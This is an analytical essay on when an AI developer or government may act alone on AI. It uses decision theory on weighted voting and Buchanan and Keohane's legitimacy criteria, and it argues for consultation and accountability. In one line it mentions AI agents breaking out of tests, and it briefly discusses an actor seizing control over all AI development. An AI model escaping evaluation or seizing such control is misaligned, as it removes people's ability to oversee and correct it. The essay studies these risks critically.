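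An actor that can't consult others can still discount its own judgement by asking how good the act would look if everyone else capable of it had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where estimates are typically off by 1 and the acts' true values vary by as much, an actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero if no one else is capable of the act. With two capable actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, but an actor that seems to be alone in wanting to act should still take that as evidence against acting.

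Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any agreed procedure would remove the bias, even letting the tallest person choose, but they prefer existing laws or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine how one would turn out. As a successful example of voluntary restraint, they describe how American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in 1974 until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where the scientists agreed on guidelines.

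National law solves only part of the problem for AI. Congress could stop American developers from each deciding alone, but the United States, China and other countries would still each have to choose whether to act alone.

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the fear of acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often so hostile to dissent that the curse helped offset that hostility.

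Both replies are plausible, but the objection is a good one against using the principle to silence whistleblowers. It has less force for AI. A mistaken leak can do serious damage, but the damage is usually limited. By contrast, Thomas Austin expected little harm when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, and nobody has been able to undo the effects. An attempt to control all AI development would be at least as hard to undo, so a good average record for mavericks is not very reassuring.

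### When a capable leader should listen

A developer or government in the lead may object that a majority vote ignores how much more it knows than its allies. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied the best way for people with the same goal but different abilities to choose between two options. The answer is a weighted majority vote. Someone who is right with probability $p$ should get a weight proportional to

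$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When votes are weighted to make a group's decision as accurate as possible, a person who is right half the time gets no weight, because their vote is no better than a coin toss. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of two experts who are right 90% of the time and three weaker judges who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one expert alone. The best weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%, because the weaker judges affect the result only when the experts disagree.

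Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time and has five allies. All six judge independently, the act is equally likely to be good or harmful before anyone looks into it, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The leader's weight is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. An ally who is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.41. If four such allies dissent and one agrees with the leader, the dissenters' net weight is 1.22, which is too little to outweigh the leader. If all five dissent, their combined weight of 2.03 outweighs the leader's. If the allies are right 70% of the time, each has a weight of 0.85, and four dissenters outweigh the leader even when the fifth ally agrees with the leader.

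| | Allies right 60% of the time | Allies right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides alone | 80% | 80% |
| Allies decide by majority, without the leader | 68.3% | 83.7% |
| Leader yields when enough allies dissent | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| Dissenters needed | All five | Four |

In the 60% case, the allies add less than one percentage point to the leader's accuracy, and letting them decide would lower it a lot. In the 70% case, they cut the leader's errors by about two fifths, and would do better than the leader even if they voted without it. A fairly small increase in the allies' competence therefore changes consulting them from mostly a courtesy into one of the most useful things the leader can do.

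The leader also has to know how competent it is. Suppose it believes it is right 80% of the time but is actually right only 60% of the time, like its allies. If it overrules them unless they all disagree with it, the decision will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% if everyone's judgment counts equally. AI companies have been surprised by their own models often enough, including when agents broke out of tests, that an honest leader should allow for the possibility that it is overestimating its competence.

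*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) provides some evidence in favour of relying on experts. Under certain assumptions about how ability varies within a panel, it finds that letting the best judge decide is optimal far more often than a simple majority, especially in large panels. This supports unilateral leadership only if others can tell that the leader is the best judge. Being ahead in building AI shows technical skill, which is different from skill at predicting how China would respond to an ultimatum.

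### When one mistake is worse than the other

The example assumed that acting wrongly and waiting wrongly cost the same. People who disagree about AI usually disagree about exactly this. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers such cases, in which the best rule may demand more than a simple majority. Let $A$ be the cost of acting when the act is harmful and $H$ the cost of holding back when it is good. If the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset, the group should act only if the weight in favour exceeds the weight against by more than

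$$\ln\frac{A}{H}.$$

If acting wrongly is ten times as bad as waiting wrongly, the leader can't act on its own judgement alone and needs the support of four of its five allies, whether they are right 60% or 70% of the time. If waiting wrongly is ten times as bad as acting wrongly, the leader should act even when all five allies object, provided they are right only 60% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, it should give way only if all five object.

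A leader who believes that delay means extinction will therefore find almost any amount of dissent unpersuasive, and the mathematics will support that conclusion. But the ratio $A/H$ is partly a value judgement about whose losses matter and how much. Technical skill gives no special authority over that judgement, so the leader shouldn't set the ratio alone.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Nitzan and Paroush's result in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* depends on demanding assumptions, including known abilities, identical preferences and independent votes. A leader and its allies could easily fail to meet any of them.

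Allies often rely on the leader's intelligence. If a leader who is right 80% of the time has the independent agreement of five allies who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that they are all correct is about 99.6%. If the allies agree only because they have read the leader's report, it is still 80%. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgements depend on each other as a single bloc, weighted by how often the bloc is right. Five allies who share one outside source would count as one ally, which isn't enough to overrule the leader. An ally that can test models itself, as Britain can through its AI Security Institute, may therefore improve the decision more than several allies that repeat what Washington or OpenAI has told them.

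Dependence causes a different problem, because an ally that needs the leader's chips or military protection may keep its doubts to itself. Suppose allies that judge correctly 70% of the time voice their disagreement only half the time. Each will then object to a good act 15% of the time and to a harmful one 35% of the time. An objection is still 2.3 times as likely when the act is harmful, so it is as strong evidence as before. But an ally will go along with a good act 85% of the time and a harmful one 65% of the time, so its agreement is much weaker evidence. Unanimous support now makes the leader only 94% sure that the act is good, and three objections should be enough to stop the leader instead of four.

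The Netherlands and Japan had limited freedom to refuse American controls on chipmaking equipment, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the policy was wise than a free choice would have been. A leader should also give a dependent ally's complaint more attention than its polite wording might suggest.

A common interest is harder to correct for. Coalition members may all profit from selling AI abroad, or all fear the same rival. They could judge accurately what is good for the coalition and still be wrong about what is good for the world. If a shared interest misleads all of them in one case in ten, they would still be wrong at least that often after adding a thousand members with the same interest. Only someone outside the coalition is likely to catch these mistakes.

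### What cooperation is worth

Some plans need allies whether or not the allies improve the decision. The wars against Iraq show how expensive it can be to go without them. The United States had the Security Council's approval for the 1991 war but not for the 2003 war. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the first war, while the United States was paying over 80% for the second.

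In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane describe what could happen if a coalition of democracies authorised military interventions and other states considered it illegitimate. Those states might close their airspace to its aircraft. Authoritarian powers might form alliances against it, and cooperation on trade or climate change could suffer. Chinese participants at meetings that one of the two scholars attended in Shanghai and Beijing vehemently opposed the idea.

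Similarly, a coalition that controlled AI might get everything it needed from its own members and still lose China's help with reporting accidents or catching a third country's secret project. The need for cooperation can therefore be a reason to consult rivals too. But this reason disappears once the leader no longer needs anyone's help, which is when the people affected by its decisions need protection most.

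### What gives a rule-setter the right to rule

An institution can be useful and widely obeyed without having a right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes being legitimate from being thought legitimate. An institution is legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and others have reason to respect those rules even when they wouldn't have chosen them. An institution that hides its misconduct can seem legitimate without being so.

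In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions," Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy. The first is whether states have consented. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimate authority to pass on. The second is whether democratic states have consented. Their consent is worth more, but a weak democracy often has little choice. A country that stays out of the World Trade Organization, for example, is at a serious disadvantage. The third is global democracy, which sets the standard too high because the world has no shared political community or institutions that could run it.

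Buchanan and Keohane propose a more complicated standard. A global institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They also expect it to:

- avoid persistent violations of basic human rights
- provide benefits that people couldn't get without it, and not fall far behind a feasible alternative
- live up to its own stated goals and procedures
- give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers to others

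They treat most of these as factors that strengthen or weaken a claim, so an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate. Openness has a special role because outsiders can rarely check the rest directly. If an institution keeps refusing to release information about its performance, people can reasonably presume that it is illegitimate, just as buyers have good reason to suspect a fault in a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

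This standard was written for institutions that many states share, and a single developer or government would struggle to meet it. A company can publish its safety tests and admit outside evaluators, but it is much less likely to let foreigners revise its goals. A coalition of democracies might do better, but only if outsiders could both read and challenge its rules.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that it is permissible to build a better alternative to the Security Council, even though they consider it legitimate, because the Council has repeatedly failed to stop atrocities and has little prospect of reform. Someone could make the same argument about the United Nations and AI, but it supports creating another institution that would meet the standard better. A state or developer that acts alone after the United Nations fails would have to show separately that it meets the standard.

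### Answering before and after

Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 proposal tries to allow pre-emptive action without leaving the actor to judge itself. It concerns preventive war, in which a state attacks because of a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. The process would work as follows:

1. The state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council.
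3. It agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards.
4. That body checks whether the evidence was accurate and the force proportionate. It also examines the claims of states that opposed the action.
5. States on the side that turns out to have been wrong face penalties.

If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. The contract could require the state to deposit compensation with a neutral party in advance, so that a powerful state couldn't refuse to pay later.

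Holding both sides responsible is the most original part. Someone who attacks over a threat that doesn't exist would face penalties, and someone who blocks necessary action might too. This addresses both the unilateralist's curse and the veto problem by discouraging people from carelessly approving or blocking action.

The proposal would be harder to apply to AI. An impartial body could check whether a rival project existed and whether the actor had described its evidence honestly. But once someone had destroyed the project, nobody could observe whether it would have caused a catastrophe. Penalties also work only if others can still impose them, and a developer or state that gained control over everyone else's AI could ignore the evaluation and probably take back the money. So the more power an act would give the actor, the more checking must happen beforehand.

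*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes Buchanan and Keohane's argument on moral grounds. Good procedures don't show that the target has done anything to deserve an attack. The engineers in a data centre may be working legally on a project whose danger is only a forecast. Compensation and an honest review would help the survivors somewhat, but they wouldn't make the victims morally liable to be killed.

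Buchanan and Keohane have since become sceptical of letting a democratic coalition authorise force, because its leaders would answer to their own voters, who might care too little about foreigners, and because the idea provoked too much hostility. In their paper on precommitment, they prefer consent in advance. A fragile democracy could authorise a chosen group of states to intervene if, for example, a military coup overthrew its government. That government could withdraw the authorisation while it was still legitimately in power. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members could also cancel the arrangement, and no member could veto the cancellation.

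### Does an emergency excuse acting without consent?

Someone who could stop an AI from destroying the world tonight shouldn't wait for a vote. Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 account leaves some room for this. They accept that an institution may fall short of their standard in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative, doing without the institution would be bad enough, and the institution is able and willing to correct its failings.

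Those conditions limit the excuse to what is necessary to end the danger, and it expires once the actor can again ask others for consent. It could justify disabling a runaway AI, but not then keeping every other country from building AI for twenty years, unless others had agreed to that in the meantime.

The leader also shouldn't be the only judge of whether there is an emergency. Suppose 1% of the situations it checks are real emergencies, and it judges correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 checks, it will identify 9 of the 10 real emergencies but also raise 99 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms will be genuine. If it acts only when two independent allies with the same accuracy confirm the danger, 88% of the alarms it acts on will be genuine. Two allies could review the evidence in hours, so even a real emergency would seldom justify acting without consulting anyone.

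A more basic problem is that AI developers have predicted this emergency for years, so there has been time to seek consent. A doctor may operate without consent on a stranger who arrives unconscious, but not on a patient who could have been asked during a month in the waiting room. Governments could decide now what would count as an AI emergency, who may respond and what they may do, much as a fragile democracy could choose its rescuers in advance. That would also meet Critch's objection to AI developers planning such action themselves. If governments refuse to discuss such an arrangement, the excuse for acting without consent becomes somewhat stronger, but only for a developer that has proposed one.

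### Can allies consent for everyone else?

Allies' consent can give a plan more support, and sometimes better judgement, but it can't replace the consent of people the allies don't represent. When Britain agreed to the use of the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement, it didn't represent anyone in Japan. A coalition of democracies that limits chip sales to Indonesia likewise lacks Indonesians' consent, even if every member votes in favour.

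Democratic allies have free media and more respect for rights, so they may seem the best available substitute for global consent. But Buchanan and Keohane point out that democratic governments are supposed to serve their own citizens. Those citizens tend to be richer than the rest of the world, so a rule that needs only their approval could easily harm the poorest. Their approval is least reliable as a substitute when the rule divides benefits between allies and outsiders, as a plan to win the AI race would.

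Supporters could answer that an authoritarian government can't consent for its people either, so the Chinese Communist Party's signature wouldn't show that Chinese citizens agreed to anything. This is true, and an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore also have less consent behind it than it appeared to. But when a government doesn't represent its people, other governments don't gain the authority to speak for them. It becomes more important to find other ways for those people to object, such as through independent organisations or scientists.

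Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. If three actors can take a step that affects millions, and two of them favour it, it seems wrong to ignore the millions. They add that some countries may be unable to act only because they once decided the technology was a bad idea and didn't develop it. Letting only countries that can act vote would leave out those that were most cautious from the beginning. However, they see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result.

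Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently and wrongly refused a good rule just 1% of the time, unanimity would block it about 86% of the time. People can have a real say without every government having a veto. For example, a large majority of countries could approve a rule, or outsiders could have the right to challenge it and force a new vote. But allies can't make their own agreement count as everyone's by describing their coalition as humanity's representative.

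### Do good results confer legitimacy later?

A leader might admit that nobody consented but say the world will be grateful for the results, and results do matter to legitimacy. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international institutions can gain some legitimacy from what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and didn't arise from a free and fair agreement. Benefits are also one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria for legitimacy. An institution that began badly can therefore earn a right to continue.

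A good outcome does not make the original act legitimate, because the actor had to decide before it knew the result, and a reckless act can turn out well. One good outcome is also weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose people think a leader is equally likely to be one who is right 80% of the time or one who is right only 50% of the time. After one success, they should put the probability that it is the better kind at about 62%, up from 50%, which is hardly enough to justify trusting it with the next decision that affects everyone.

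Later approval can also be misleading. People who died or lost their livelihoods because of the act may be unable to vote on it, and a leader that controls the most capable AI could influence what others believe about its record. Approval would count for more if people could see the evidence, criticise the leader safely and remove it from power.

Before acting, a leader that expects good results to justify its leadership could say publicly what it expects to achieve, agree to let someone independent measure the outcome, and agree to give up its powers on a fixed date unless the people affected renew them. If it refuses, it is asking those people to accept its own judgement both on whether to act and on whether the results were good.
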